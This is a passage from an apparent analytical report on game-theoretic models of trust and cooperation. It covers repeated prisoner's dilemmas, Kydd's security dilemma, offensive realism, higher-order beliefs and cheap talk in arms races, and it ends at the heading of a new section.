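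Suppose her partner is not committed. If he defects after she has cooperated, he gains a little in that round, but she learns that he is an ordinary player. The backward reasoning then applies to all the remaining rounds, and he loses all later cooperation. While enough rounds remain, he does better by behaving exactly as a committed player would. Kreps and his co-authors prove that he does so with certainty as long as more than a certain number of rounds remain. In the running game, that number is 6/q + 2, where q is the probability she assigns to his being committed. It is 62 rounds when q is 10% and 602 when q is 1%.

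They also show that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. In any equilibrium where no other equilibrium would be better for both players, neither defects while more than 6/q + 3 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds with q at 10%, that means at least 937 rounds of cooperation. These limits are loose. In one of their examples, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, though it should occur only in the last one.

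Her trust in him does not grow during these rounds. Both kinds of partner cooperate, so by Bayes' rule she learns nothing from his cooperation, and q is still 10% after hundreds of rounds. She cooperates because both kinds of partner have reason to, at least until the end is near. They can both cooperate even if she knows that he is not committed, provided he is not sure that she knows. He then keeps pretending to be committed in the hope of deceiving her, and she cooperates because she profits too.

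The weak point is the assumption that anyone would be committed to tit for tat. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* offers an explanation with an evolutionary model in which such players survive alongside rational ones. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a different kind of doubt can also help, since cooperation becomes possible with a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds.

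In their second model, Kreps and his colleagues use a doubt closer to trust in Kydd's sense. Each player sees a small chance that the other "enjoys" cooperation when it is returned, meaning that R is greater than T for that player. In one equilibrium, both then cooperate until the last few rounds. A little trust can therefore be enough in a long game, but the doubt must exist on both sides. If everyone knows that one player prefers to exploit, he will defect in the last round, so even a trustworthy partner will defect then too, and cooperation unravels from there. Even with doubt on both sides, cooperation is not certain, because each side cooperates only if it expects the other to. If a player might instead be playing tit-for-tat, every equilibrium of a long enough game includes a good deal of cooperation.

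### When players do not know each other's patience

So far both players have had the same d, and both have known it. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, let each player know her own patience but not her partner's. Their game has T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0, so grim trigger requires a d of at least 1/3. A player with less patience than that always defects. A more patient player cooperates if she thinks the probability that her partner will cooperate is at least

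(1 − d) / 2d,

which is the general formula above with these payoffs. The threshold is 1/2 for a player whose d is 1/2, and 1/6 for one whose d is 3/4. The more patient player can accept worse odds because she puts more weight on the later rounds that cooperation might bring.

To cooperate in repeated play, both players must be patient, and each must also think it likely enough that the other is patient, that the other thinks the same of her, and so on. Maor and Solan show that this infinite list of conditions reduces to a few, chiefly that each cooperating player is patient enough and thinks it probable enough that the other will cooperate.

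In one of their examples, each player's d is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. To cooperate, a player with a d of 1/2 needs at least a 1/2 chance of meeting a cooperator, while a player with a d of 3/4 needs only 1/6. In one equilibrium both of these groups cooperate, which makes the chance 2/3, enough for both. In a second equilibrium only players with a d of 3/4 cooperate, so the chance is 1/3, and players with a d of 1/2 defect because they expect others like them to defect.

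Even slight doubt about a partner's patience can have a large effect. In another example, each player knows the other's patience almost exactly and thinks it equally likely to be a little above or a little below her own. A player with a d of just over 1/3 could cooperate if she were sure of her partner, but she sees nearly an even chance that his d is below 1/3 and he will defect, so she defects. Slightly more patient players may face partners like her, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies to increasingly patient players, up to those for whom an even chance of cooperation is enough. The minimum patience needed for cooperation rises from 1/3 to 1/2, however small the doubt. In the running game, the same argument would raise it from 0.5 to 0.6, the value at which grim trigger becomes risk-dominant.

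The amount of trust needed in repeated play depends on the kind of doubt the players have. Maor and Solan find that players can cooperate in almost all the cases in which fully informed players could, if their true patience is very probably close to common knowledge. Patience is close to common knowledge when each player is nearly sure of it, nearly sure that the other is nearly sure, and so on.

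Players can sometimes resolve doubts about each other's patience by forgoing mutual cooperation in the first round. Suppose the first player's d is 1/2, and she thinks her partner's is more likely to be 1/4 than 1/2. She will not cooperate at the start. But there is an equilibrium in which she defects in the first round and cooperates afterward only if he cooperated. If he is patient (d = 1/2), he cooperates and gets 0 in that round, and both cooperate from the second round on. His discounted total is 3, compared with 2 if he had defected throughout. If he is impatient (d = 1/4), cooperating in the first round would bring him at most about 1.08, while defecting throughout brings about 1.33, so he defects. She therefore needs no minimum confidence in him at the start, because she risks nothing until he has shown that he is patient.

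### Assurance and trust

Some scholars deny that cooperation in repeated play involves trust. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd argues that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate because they fear punishment, and that trust, as he defines it, plays no part. James sees a paradox. Trust seems to require vulnerability to exploitation, but it is doubtful that people are vulnerable when incentives make their partners reliable.

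In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994) distinguish assurance from trust. Assurance is the perception that a partner's incentives will lead him to cooperate. Trust is a bias toward judging a partner more favorably than one's incomplete information about him supports. By these definitions, a player who relies on the threat of grim trigger has assurance.

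But she cannot tell from incentives alone what her partner will do. At d=0.75 he has good reason to cooperate if he expects her to play grim trigger, but not if he expects her to defect. She must still believe there is at least a 20% chance that he is playing grim trigger, and she loses 1 if he is not, so she is less vulnerable than in a single meeting but still needs some trust. In an experiment by Boczoń and her colleagues, letting participants exchange messages before play raised cooperation after the first round from under 1% to 80%. The payoffs were unchanged, which suggests that participants had lacked confidence in what the others would do.

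This confidence is a belief about conduct, so it counts as trust under Gambetta's definition but not under Kydd's. The case is less clear when a player doesn't know how patient her partner is, because she must then judge what he wants. Over the whole game at d=0.75, a patient partner prefers the 12 he gets from mutual cooperation to the 8 he gets from exploiting her, which looks like Kydd's condition for trustworthiness. Unlike the preference Kydd describes, though, this one depends on her ability to punish him. If d fell to 0.4, perhaps because he expected to leave office soon, he would prefer to exploit her, whereas a partner with stag hunt preferences would still prefer to cooperate.

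Although Kydd sometimes treats trust and repetition separately, his earlier article *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000) includes a model in which trust arises between players who are not altruistic but deal with each other repeatedly.

The distinction between assurance and trust matters in practice because the threat of ending a relationship protects a player only within that relationship. Yamagishi and Yamagishi argue that people commonly deal with uncertainty by committing themselves to a known partner, which becomes a disadvantage when better opportunities lie elsewhere, and that trust, in their sense, helps people to leave. *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe, 1998) reports two experiments that tested part of this theory, one of the few direct checks on the distinction. Uncertainty made participants more likely to commit to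 particular partners, and those with high general trust in others did so less often than those with low trust.

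## Why must both sides trust, and is that enough?

The threat of retaliation protects a player only if she can still carry it out after being betrayed. A state that loses its army in a surprise attack may never be able to punish the attacker. When one encounter can decide the outcome, each side has to rely on its judgment of what the other wants, and each knows the other is doing the same.

### Kydd's one-round game

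In Kydd's basic model of the security dilemma, two players choose simultaneously in a single round, each unsure whether the other is trustworthy. Both levels of trust are common knowledge, so A knows how much B trusts A, B knows that A knows, and so on. An untrustworthy player always defects, so only a trustworthy player has a decision to make. With the stag hunt payoffs R=2, T=1, P=0 and S=−1, that player's trust threshold is 1/2.

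A peaceful equilibrium is one in which each player cooperates if trustworthy. Suppose both sides expect this behaviour. A then thinks B will cooperate with a probability equal to A's trust in B, so a trustworthy A will cooperate if that trust is at least 1/2. Likewise, a trustworthy B will cooperate if its trust in A is at least 1/2. If either side's trust is lower, that side would rather defect even if trustworthy, so the peaceful equilibrium doesn't exist.

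Acemoglu and Wolitzky state this as a proposition about mistrust, the probability each side assigns to the other being a "bad" type. A peaceful equilibrium exists only if neither side's mistrust exceeds a cutoff. Otherwise, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If the cutoff is 50%, for example, two states that each have 60% trust in the other can keep the peace, but a pair with 100% and 40% cannot, although their average trust is higher.

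If the two sides have different payoffs, they have different thresholds. Suppose one state is behind a mountain range and would lose little if its neighbour exploited it, so its S is −1/3. The neighbour is on an open plain and has an S of −3. The sheltered state needs only 25% trust and the exposed one needs 75%, so peace between them depends mostly on how much the exposed state trusts the sheltered one.

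### When only one side trusts

Suppose A and B are both trustworthy and face the stag hunt payoffs from the running example. A is certain that B is trustworthy, but B puts the chance that A is trustworthy at 0.4.

B's position is easier to work out. Even if B is sure that a trustworthy A will cooperate, B expects 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2 from cooperating and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 from defecting. Any doubt about whether a trustworthy A will cooperate makes cooperating even less attractive, so B defects in either case.

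A knows how little B trusts it, so it can follow this reasoning and expects B to defect. In that case, A would get −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it defects too, even though it has no doubts about B's motives. Both get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

A's trust in B is not enough for cooperation here because B's conduct depends on B's opinion of A. If A had not known about B's doubts, it would have cooperated and lost 1 to a state that had no wish to exploit it. A's defection also does not correct B's opinion. Both types of A would have defected, so B's trust stays at 0.4.

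B has reason to be wary, however. If its estimate is accurate, six out of ten states in A's position are untrustworthy. If each side had 40% trust in the other, with both estimates accurate and the types independent, both states would be trustworthy in only 16% of pairs. In the other 84%, at least one would be out to exploit the other.

Kydd reaches a similar conclusion with a richer model, in which each side gets some imperfect information about the other before choosing. He calls conflicts between two security seekers tragic and writes that they are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts". Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote this claim and argue that it need not hold once states meet repeatedly and sometimes misread each other.

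### Why enough trust may still not bring peace

If both sides' trust reaches the threshold, peace becomes possible but not assured, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. This was true of the two neighbours, who trusted each other completely and still armed every year.

The threshold applies to the chance that the other side will cooperate, which is the level of trust multiplied by the probability that a trustworthy opponent would cooperate. In the running stag hunt example, this product has to be at least 1/2, so the more a player trusts the other's motives, the less confident the player needs to be that a trustworthy opponent would cooperate.

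| Trust in the other's motives | Lowest acceptable chance that a trustworthy opponent cooperates |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

Yoder and Haynes note that Kydd assumes this chance is 100% whenever both sides have enough trust, because they do better in peace. With 60% trust on both sides, for instance, a trustworthy player has an expected payoff of 0.8 in the peaceful equilibrium and 0 in the other. If two trustworthy players could choose an equilibrium together, they would choose the peaceful one.

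But the two sides choose separately, and each may wonder whether the other will risk cooperating. Talking beforehand may not settle this. In this report's stag hunt example, a player who plans to defect still gains if the other cooperates (1 rather than 0), so he has a reason to promise cooperation whatever he plans to do.

The equilibrium with the higher payoff can also be the riskier one. If S is −3, the threshold is 75%. With 80% trust on both sides, a trustworthy player expects 1 in the peaceful equilibrium, which is better than in the previous example. Yet she should cooperate only if she is about 94% sure that a trustworthy opponent will too. It seems optimistic to assume that two governments would be that confident of each other's cooperation just because peace has the higher payoff.

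Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, give a more technical reason for keeping the all-defect equilibrium. In the games they study, the two states are slightly unsure whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual defection is then the only equilibrium. A theorist who had ruled it out as unrealistic would have no equilibrium left.

The best support for Kydd's assumption comes from changing the order of moves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when one state moves first and the other usually sees that move correctly, the all-defect equilibrium disappears if the first state has enough trust. The first mover can count on a trustworthy second mover to return the cooperation it sees, because R is greater than T. With the payoffs from the running example and no misreading, the first mover needs a trust level of only 1/3.

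Taking turns would let even the lopsided pair cooperate. If B moved first, its 40% trust would be enough, and A would cooperate in return. If A moved first, it would cooperate because it is certain of B, and B could respond to what it saw A do instead of relying on its low trust in A. Kydd's assumption is therefore reasonable for governments that act in turn and can watch each other. It is much harder to defend for decisions that both sides make in secret at about the same time, such as whether to prepare a surprise attack.

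### The case that states can never trust enough

Offensive realists think that great powers never trust each other enough to cooperate seriously. The political scientist John Mearsheimer set out the theory in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok, 2025) lists its five assumptions: no government stands above states, great powers have the means to hurt one another, no state can ever be sure of another's intentions, survival is every great power's primary goal, and great powers are rational. Mearsheimer concludes that the safest course is to become as powerful as possible.

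The assumption about intentions is essential. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the structural school to which Mearsheimer also belongs, derived security competition from only anarchy and the wish to survive. In an interview in *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer calls this a mistake and says there would be no security competition if states could be certain of one another's intentions.

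Rosato's 2015 *International Security* policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, explains why states cannot be sure of each other's intentions. A state's plans for using force are private. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know them, and those people can lie. Other states could try to infer the plans from the kind of country they are dealing with, but historians with archives and hindsight still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony.

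Rosato argues that a state's conduct is not much better as evidence of its intentions. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove that they are peaceful, because doing so would make them vulnerable. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Conduct can also mislead, since an aggressor has reason to look peaceful so that its victims relax, and a peaceful state may want to look aggressive to deter attackers. Even if a state did establish a rival's current intentions, new leaders or a shift in power could change them.

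Rosato also argues that knowing a state's goals would not be enough, since a state that wants only security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals. He is therefore objecting to Kydd's definition of trust as well as to high levels of it. By "intentions" Rosato means plans to use force, which are closer to conduct than to motives. In the model's terms, he doubts both that the other state is trustworthy and that a trustworthy state would cooperate.

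Mearsheimer describes a further danger in *Realists as Idealists* (2011), his reply to Charles Glaser. Defensive realists such as Glaser think states can often protect themselves best through restraint. Glaser also holds that great powers have often behaved recklessly. Mearsheimer accepts the claim about recklessness for the sake of argument and asks what would happen to the first state that took Glaser's advice. It would be surrounded by states that might start wars no rational state would start. Threats would be less likely to deter them, and allies might arrive late or not at all. The state would therefore be wise to gain as much power as it could, and sometimes even to attack a rising rival before the rival grew too strong.

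### A very high threshold, or no trust at all

One way to express this argument in the model is to make the sucker's payoff S extremely low. If cooperating alone could mean the end of the state, S might be −99 instead of −1, which raises the trust threshold from 50% to 99%. If survival is worth infinitely more than anything else, the threshold is 100%. A state that is "never sure" of the other side then won't cooperate, however good its evidence.

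Slenzok thinks the theory does depend on treating survival as absolute. He accepts that no state can be sure of another's intentions, but notes that investors cannot be sure of the market either, and they still invest. Canadians know, though not with certainty, that the United States will not overrun them any time soon. To get from uncertainty to expecting the worst, the theory needs another premise, which Slenzok identifies as the idea that no amount of any other good could make up for a loss of security.

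Even if national survival is worth a great deal, the threshold may be lower than this argument suggests, because most betrayals do not destroy a country. Suppose destruction counts as −1,000, but only one betrayal in a hundred leads to it and the rest count as −1. S is then about −11, and the threshold is about 92%. This is still high, but evidence could conceivably meet it.

Defecting can be fatal too. The threshold depends on P − S, and the risk that an arms race ends in a ruinous war lowers P. If S is −99 but P is −90, the threshold falls from 99% to 90%. Mearsheimer concedes that a state which goes on the offensive to protect itself from reckless rivals will probably make them more aggressive. Slenzok counts four failures (Napoleonic France, Germany twice, and Japan) among the five bids for regional hegemony that Mearsheimer discusses in his book, and most of the four ended in the destruction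 of the state that made the bid.

Offensive realists sometimes go further than claiming that the threshold is high. Mearsheimer wrote in 2001 that states "must make worst-case assumptions about their rivals' intentions", which amounts to setting trust at zero. If the threshold is merely high, a state will become more willing to cooperate when better defences reduce the harm from betrayal, or when it gets good evidence about its rival. If trust is zero, neither makes any difference, because a state that is certain of betrayal prefers P to S however small the gap.

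### Possibility and probability

Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), describes the worst-case approach as acting on the possibility of conflict rather than its probability. He finds three reasons for it in the writings of Waltz, Mearsheimer and others: war can be catastrophic, intentions are uncertain and can change, and a state can rely only on its own defences. He argues that even if all three are true, a rational state could accept a small risk of attack because military preparations are expensive. He thinks the conclusions of these theories depend mainly on the worst-case assumption rather than on anarchy, and that this assumption rests on an unstated belief that people are naturally very fearful.

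Governments sometimes accept such risks. Brooks mentions that Britain in the mid-1930s and the Soviet Union in the late 1980s gave up some short-term military protection for the sake of their economies. The British example shows that states do not always assume the worst, but because Germany was rearming at the time, it also shows why offensive realists think they should.

Glaser and Kydd also hold that a rational state has to weigh probabilities. Both contributed to *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), a set of replies to a longer article by Rosato. In GW Magazine, Glaser objects that the pessimists overlook how cooperation can reduce fear, and how geography and technology affect a state's military capabilities. Reducing fear can raise trust, while geography and technology can make betrayal less damaging and so lower the threshold of trust needed to cooperate.

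Kydd calls his position Bayesian realism. According to Acharya and Ramsay, offensive and defensive realism both treat all states as security seekers, while Bayesian realism allows states to have different aims. It also treats trust as varying from one pair of states to another. If every state sought only security and all of them knew it, trust in Kydd's sense would be complete. Because some states may be greedy, the others have reason to be afraid, but how afraid they should be depends on the evidence. Bayesian realism therefore doesn't predict peace or conflict in general. Two states will compete if either has too little trust, and can cooperate if both have enough.

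This answers the claim that rational states must treat trust as zero, but not the claim that they seldom have enough of it. A state that weighs every probability correctly will still arm if it needs 99% trust to cooperate and has only 90%. If Rosato is right that greedy states imitate peaceful ones well, then by Bayes' rule a friendly gesture should hardly change anyone's mind.

His point about the future is harder to answer, though its force depends on how long a state's decision binds it. Suppose a trustworthy government has a 3% chance each year of being replaced by an untrustworthy one, which then stays in power. A state that is certain its neighbour is trustworthy today should be only about 54% confident that it will still be trustworthy in twenty years. If the state needs 75% confidence to cooperate, it should not commit to going without defences for that long. But it could cooperate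 one year at a time, with 97% confidence at each renewal, provided it noticed a change of government and could rearm before the new one attacked.

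## Can doubts about the other's doubts prevent cooperation?

In Kydd's one-round game, each side knows exactly how much the other trusts it. Governments seldom know this about a rival. Government A therefore has to estimate how much government B trusts it, because that trust affects whether B will cooperate, and B has to estimate A's estimate. Game theorists call such beliefs about the other side's beliefs higher-order beliefs.

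*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) quotes an illustration from the economist Thomas Schelling. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the man wants to shoot, or that the man expects the burglar to shoot, and either belief is a reason to fire first.

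Doubts about the other's doubts can prevent cooperation even between two states with plenty of trust. Lowering S from −1 to −2 in the running stag hunt example raises the trust threshold from 1/2 to 2/3. Suppose A and B are both trustworthy, A is certain that B is, and B has 80% trust in A. If both knew all this, they could cooperate. But suppose A thinks B's trust is equally likely to be 80% or 40%. At 40% B would defect, so A sees at most a 1/2 chance that B will cooperate, which is below the 2/3 threshold, and A defects. If B knows A's beliefs, B expects this and defects too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call A's problem misunderstanding, to distinguish it from mistrust of the other side's motives.

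### A small doubt about which game it is

Acharya and Ramsay show that doubts about the other's doubts can prevent cooperation even when they arise only many levels up. In their model, the original doubt is about how far military technology favours the attacker (the offence–defence balance). If the technology favours attack, a state gains more by exploiting the other than by cooperating with it, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is a stag hunt. They think the model fits the outbreak of the First World War, when governments were unsure how much they would gain by striking first. It does not fit the Second, when the doubt was about Germany's aims.

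A number represents the balance, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if that number is zero or lower and a stag hunt if it is higher. In the first example, one state observes the number exactly. The other state's reading can be off by up to x in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Each state therefore knows that the other's reading is within x of its own and is as likely to be lower as higher.

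Suppose x is 3 and the required belief is 2/3, so a state in the stag hunt should cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that the other will. A state with a reading below −3 is certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it defects. If a state's reading is −2.5, the other's could be anywhere from −5.5 to 0.5. About 42% of that range lies below −3, where the other would defect, so the chance of cooperation is at most 58% and this state defects as well. At a reading of −2, a third of the range lies below −3, so the chance of cooperation is at most 2/3. Every state with a reading below −2 therefore defects.

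But then a state with a reading slightly above −2 has to worry that its rival's reading is below −2. The same calculation raises the cut-off to −1, then to 0, then to 1, and so on. Each step raises the cut-off by x/3, or by x(2p − 1) if the required belief is p. The cut-off eventually passes every possible reading, so no state cooperates.

A shorter argument also shows that no state cooperates. If some did, the one with the lowest reading among them would face an even chance that the other's reading was lower still, in which case the other would defect. Its chance of meeting a cooperator would therefore be at most 1/2. It needs a chance of at least 2/3 to cooperate, so it would do better to defect, which contradicts the assumption that it cooperates.

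States defect here despite being very sure of each other. With a reading above 3, a state is certain that the game is a stag hunt. Above 6, it is also certain that the other is certain of this, and above 9, that the other is certain that it is certain. A state with a reading of 100 has 33 such levels of certainty. It still defects, because the cut-off reaches 100 after more than a hundred steps. More accurate readings don't prevent this. If x were 0.003, each step would be only 0.001 long, but the steps would still continue without end.

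### What the result depends on

The contagion can start only if some readings are low enough to make a state certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If both states knew that a prisoner's dilemma was impossible, neither would be sure to defect.

For these doubts to rule out cooperation, the required belief must also be higher than the chance a state with a good reading gives to the other's reading being at least as high as its own. When errors are symmetric, that chance is 1/2. If states were more suspicious, a lower required belief would be enough. For example, if each thought there was a 70% chance that the other had the lower reading, any required belief above 30% would rule out cooperation.

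The result also depends on the players choosing simultaneously. Suppose instead that A moves first, B sees A's move correctly, and A's reading is above 6. A is then certain that B is certain they are in a stag hunt, and that B will return its cooperation. A needs only these two levels of certainty to cooperate safely.

Acharya and Ramsay say their model supports the logic of offensive realism, but they don't fully endorse the theory because the model cannot show when its assumptions hold for real rivals.

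### When the required belief is below one half

With symmetric errors and a required belief below 1/2, the step x(2p − 1) is negative, so the contagion does not spread upward. Acharya and Ramsay give an example with a required belief of 1/3 that has an equilibrium in which every state with a high enough reading cooperates. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the model does not determine whether the states will cooperate.

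The earlier paper *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) shows which equilibrium two players reach when each gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs. As the errors become very small, players who rule out bad strategies step by step end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric stag hunt, this equilibrium is mutual cooperation if the required belief that the other will cooperate is below 1/2, and mutual defection if it is above 1/2.

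In an example from *Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000), a player who defects always gets 0. A player who cooperates gets v if the other player cooperates and v − 1 if not. When v is between 0 and 1, this is a stag hunt with a required belief of 1 − v. Defecting is dominant when v is below 0, and cooperating is dominant when v is above 1. Each player sees v with a small random error.

A player with a reading just above 0 sees about an even chance that the other's reading is below 0, in which case the other will defect. Her expected payoff from cooperating is then at most about −1/2, so she defects. A player with a reading just below 1 sees about an even chance that the other's reading is above 1, in which case the other will cooperate. Her expected payoff from cooperating is then at least about 1/2, so she cooperates. Repeating this reasoning extends defection to higher readings and cooperation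 to lower ones, until the two meet at 1/2. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, only defection spreads, because no reading, however good, makes cooperation dominant.

If both players get a reading of 0.4, each needs to be 60% confident that the other will cooperate, and both defect. Yet with accurate enough readings, each can be almost certain that v is above 0.2, almost certain that the other is almost certain of it, and so on for any finite number of levels. They could cooperate if it were common knowledge that v was above 0.2.

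Morris and Shin also describe a result by Kajii and Morris showing that cooperation can survive many other kinds of doubt. If the payoffs are almost certainly those of the stag hunt, and the two players' required beliefs add up to no more than 100%, there is always an equilibrium in which both almost always cooperate. The state behind the mountain range and its neighbour on the plain, which needed 25% and 75%, just meet this condition. Reducing the harm from betrayal therefore lowers the trust each side needs and, if the reduction is large enough, also prevents small doubts from ruling out cooperation.

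### A small chance of a state that always arms

Baliga and Sjöström study how doubts can spread when states differ in ways they can't observe in each other. Two states decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming, both financial and political, but not the other's. Nearly all states have stag hunt payoffs. The lower a state's cost of arming, the more confident it must be that the other will hold back before it does so itself. A few states have such low costs that they always arm.

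Suppose 1% of states always arm, and each of the rest arms unless it is confident enough that the other state won't. The confidence they require is spread evenly between 20% and 100%. Because of the 1%, states that need more than 99% confidence arm too. That raises the share of arming states to 2.2%, so states that need more than 97.8% confidence also arm, and the share rises to 3.8%. The share passes one half after eleven rounds of this reasoning and reaches 100% after fifteen. An arms race is then certain, although nearly every pair of states would prefer that neither armed.

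Risk dominance doesn't determine the outcome in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Two states that each need only 20% confidence that the other won't arm still arm against each other, whereas van Damme and Carlsson's result would have them cooperate. The results differ because the models let players infer different things about each other. In van Damme and Carlsson's model, a player with a favorable reading knows that the other's reading is probably favorable too. In Baliga and Sjöström's, a state learns nothing about its rival's cost of arming from its own, so even a very peaceful state has to allow for every kind of opponent.

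The contagion spreads only if states differ enough in how much confidence they need. If the other 99% all needed between 20% and 60% confidence, none of them would arm because of a 1% risk, and the contagion would stop. Baliga and Sjöström point out that this is why Kydd's model, which has only two types of state, has no such contagion. In that model, a security seeker has no reason to arm if greedy states are rare.

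The doubt must also be mutual. Suppose everyone knows that A needs 90% confidence. B then knows that A will hold back if the only threat to A is the 1% of states that always arm. There is an equilibrium in which A holds back, and B does too unless it is one of that 1%.

### Why talk can stop one arms race and not another

Baliga and Sjöström next let the two states exchange messages before deciding. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs or bind either state. Every state wants its rival to stay unarmed, so every state seems to have the same reason to sound peaceful. If so, the messages would carry no information.

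Nor would it help if the tougher states said "Hawk" and the gentler ones "Dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race would then still be certain. But there is an equilibrium in which only states of middling toughness say "Hawk". Solving their equations for the example above gives three groups:

| Group | Share of states | Confidence needed to hold back | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 20% to 85% | Dove |
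| Fairly tough | 6% | 85% to 90% | Hawk |
| Very tough | 14% | Above 90%, or always arms | Dove |

If both say "Hawk", neither arms, except that a state from the 1% would arm even if it had sent this message. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm. If both say "Dove", the normal states don't arm, but the very tough ones do.

Each group has a reason to keep to its message. A normal state that said "Hawk" would end up in an arms race with the 94% of states that say "Dove". A very tough state wants its rival unarmed, and the chance of that is 80% if it says "Dove" but only 6% if it says "Hawk". A fairly tough state cares more about knowing what its rival will do. After two "Dove" messages it would be only about 85% sure that the other would hold back, which is not sure enough for it to hold back itself. If it says "Hawk", it can safely hold back when the other also says "Hawk" and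 arm otherwise.

This arrangement breaks the contagion because no state that says "Dove" needs between 85% and 90% confidence that its rival will hold back. The very tough states still arm, but a normal state that hears "Dove" is about 85% sure that its rival will hold back, which is just enough for even the most nervous normal state to do the same.

With these messages, neither side arms in about 65% of pairs and both arm in about 13%. In the other 22%, a very tough state arms against a normal one that has held back. If only 0.1% of states always armed, neither side would arm in about 86% of pairs. In both cases, both sides would arm in every pair without talk. Baliga and Sjöström show that some exploitation is unavoidable, because a state that always arms would never reveal itself. Talk also doesn't guarantee peace, because there are equilibria in which states ignore the messages.

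They find the same strategies in history. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement with Britain that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Like a very tough state that says "Dove", he had no intention of keeping to it. They compare the fairly tough state's strategy to that of Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These labels rest on hindsight, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

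Acharya and Ramsay add cheap talk to their model and find that in many cases both states still defect. This happens if only one state can speak and it chooses from a finite list of messages. It also happens if both can speak, each has two possible messages, and the required belief is above 7/8. In a version where the readings are whole numbers, no form of cheap talk helps. These results assume that T is greater than P, so that even a state that plans to defect wants the other to cooperate.

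Talk fails because a state that plans to defect sends whatever message is most likely to make the other side cooperate. There is some lowest reading at which any state would cooperate after an exchange of messages. A state with a slightly lower reading will defect, but the other side cannot tell it from a state at the threshold, so the doubt that started the contagion remains.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, all states also want an unarmed rival, but arming costs some more than others, so some will risk an arms race to be certain of the other's move. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, states differ only in their readings of a fact that affects them both, and two states with nearly the same reading want nearly the same things. Acharya and Ramsay do not attribute the failure of talk to the link between the two sides' information alone, because talk works in an earlier example by Baliga and Morris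 where information is also linked. They leave open whether a richer exchange between both sides could help in their own model. Diplomacy therefore looks more promising when governments are unsure how much the other wants to arm than when they are unsure whether the other also thinks that attacking doesn't pay.

### When states can do more than talk

Both models exclude costly signals, which are acts that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by copying. Acharya and Ramsay suspect that such signals would work in many situations, but they did not study them. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) finds that private reassurance at a moderate cost makes conflict less likely to start, while cheap talk conveys nothing in the basic version of its model. This supports the idea that costly signals can help when the doubt is about motives, but it does not show that they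 could convince a rival that both sides read the military balance in the same way.

### How literally to take the chain

Hardly anyone could follow a chain of a hundred beliefs. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, used choices in an experiment to estimate that 93% of subjects were rational and 71% also believed that others were rational. An estimated 44% also believed that others held this belief, and 22% went at least one level further.

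These levels correspond to the first steps in Acharya and Ramsay's example with x = 3. A rational state defects if its reading is below −3. If it also believes the other is rational, it defects below −2, and the next two levels raise the cut-off to −1 and 0. If a government reasoned only that far, the argument would give it no reason to defect at a reading of 100. Governments have analysts and more time than experimental subjects, but it is hard to imagine them taking a hundred further steps. Acharya and Ramsay themselves call the chain "a metaphor for the deep fears, suspicions, and doubts" that leaders have about one another.

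Morris and Shin offer a better defence of the contagion argument: people can arrive at the behaviour it predicts without following its reasoning. A player who follows the principle of indifference treats the other's two moves as equally likely, so she defects if she must be at least 2/3 sure of the other's cooperation before cooperating herself. The contagion argument gives this rule a justification it would otherwise lack.

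But if governments defect because they follow the simple rule, their problem is ordinary uncertainty about what the other will do, and evidence could reduce it. A government that has watched its rival show restraint for twenty years has no reason to treat the rival's two possible moves as equally likely. The two states in Acharya and Ramsay's model choose only once, so they have no such record.

Morris and Shin also point out that models of this kind assume the players share exact knowledge of how the errors in their readings arise, even though they don't share exact knowledge of the payoffs. This assumption is hard to defend literally, since the models were meant to avoid unrealistic assumptions about common knowledge.

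It makes a practical difference whether the two sides share information openly or each hold it privately. Suppose each side will cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to do so. They can cooperate if each thinks it at least 2/3 likely that the game is a stag hunt, at least 2/3 likely that the other thinks so, and so on without end. Private readings with symmetric errors never meet this condition. For any range of good readings, a state whose own reading is at the bottom of the range thinks there is an even chance that the other's reading is below it, so it cannot be 2/3 confident that the other's reading is also good.

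A public event can remove every level of doubt at once. Suppose both governments send observers to the same weapons test, each sees the other's observers there, and the test clearly shows that defence has the advantage. Each government then knows what the other knows. A joint inspection or a published measurement could have the same effect, provided that both governments believe the source and each knows that the other does.

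## Can rivals who trust too little build trust?

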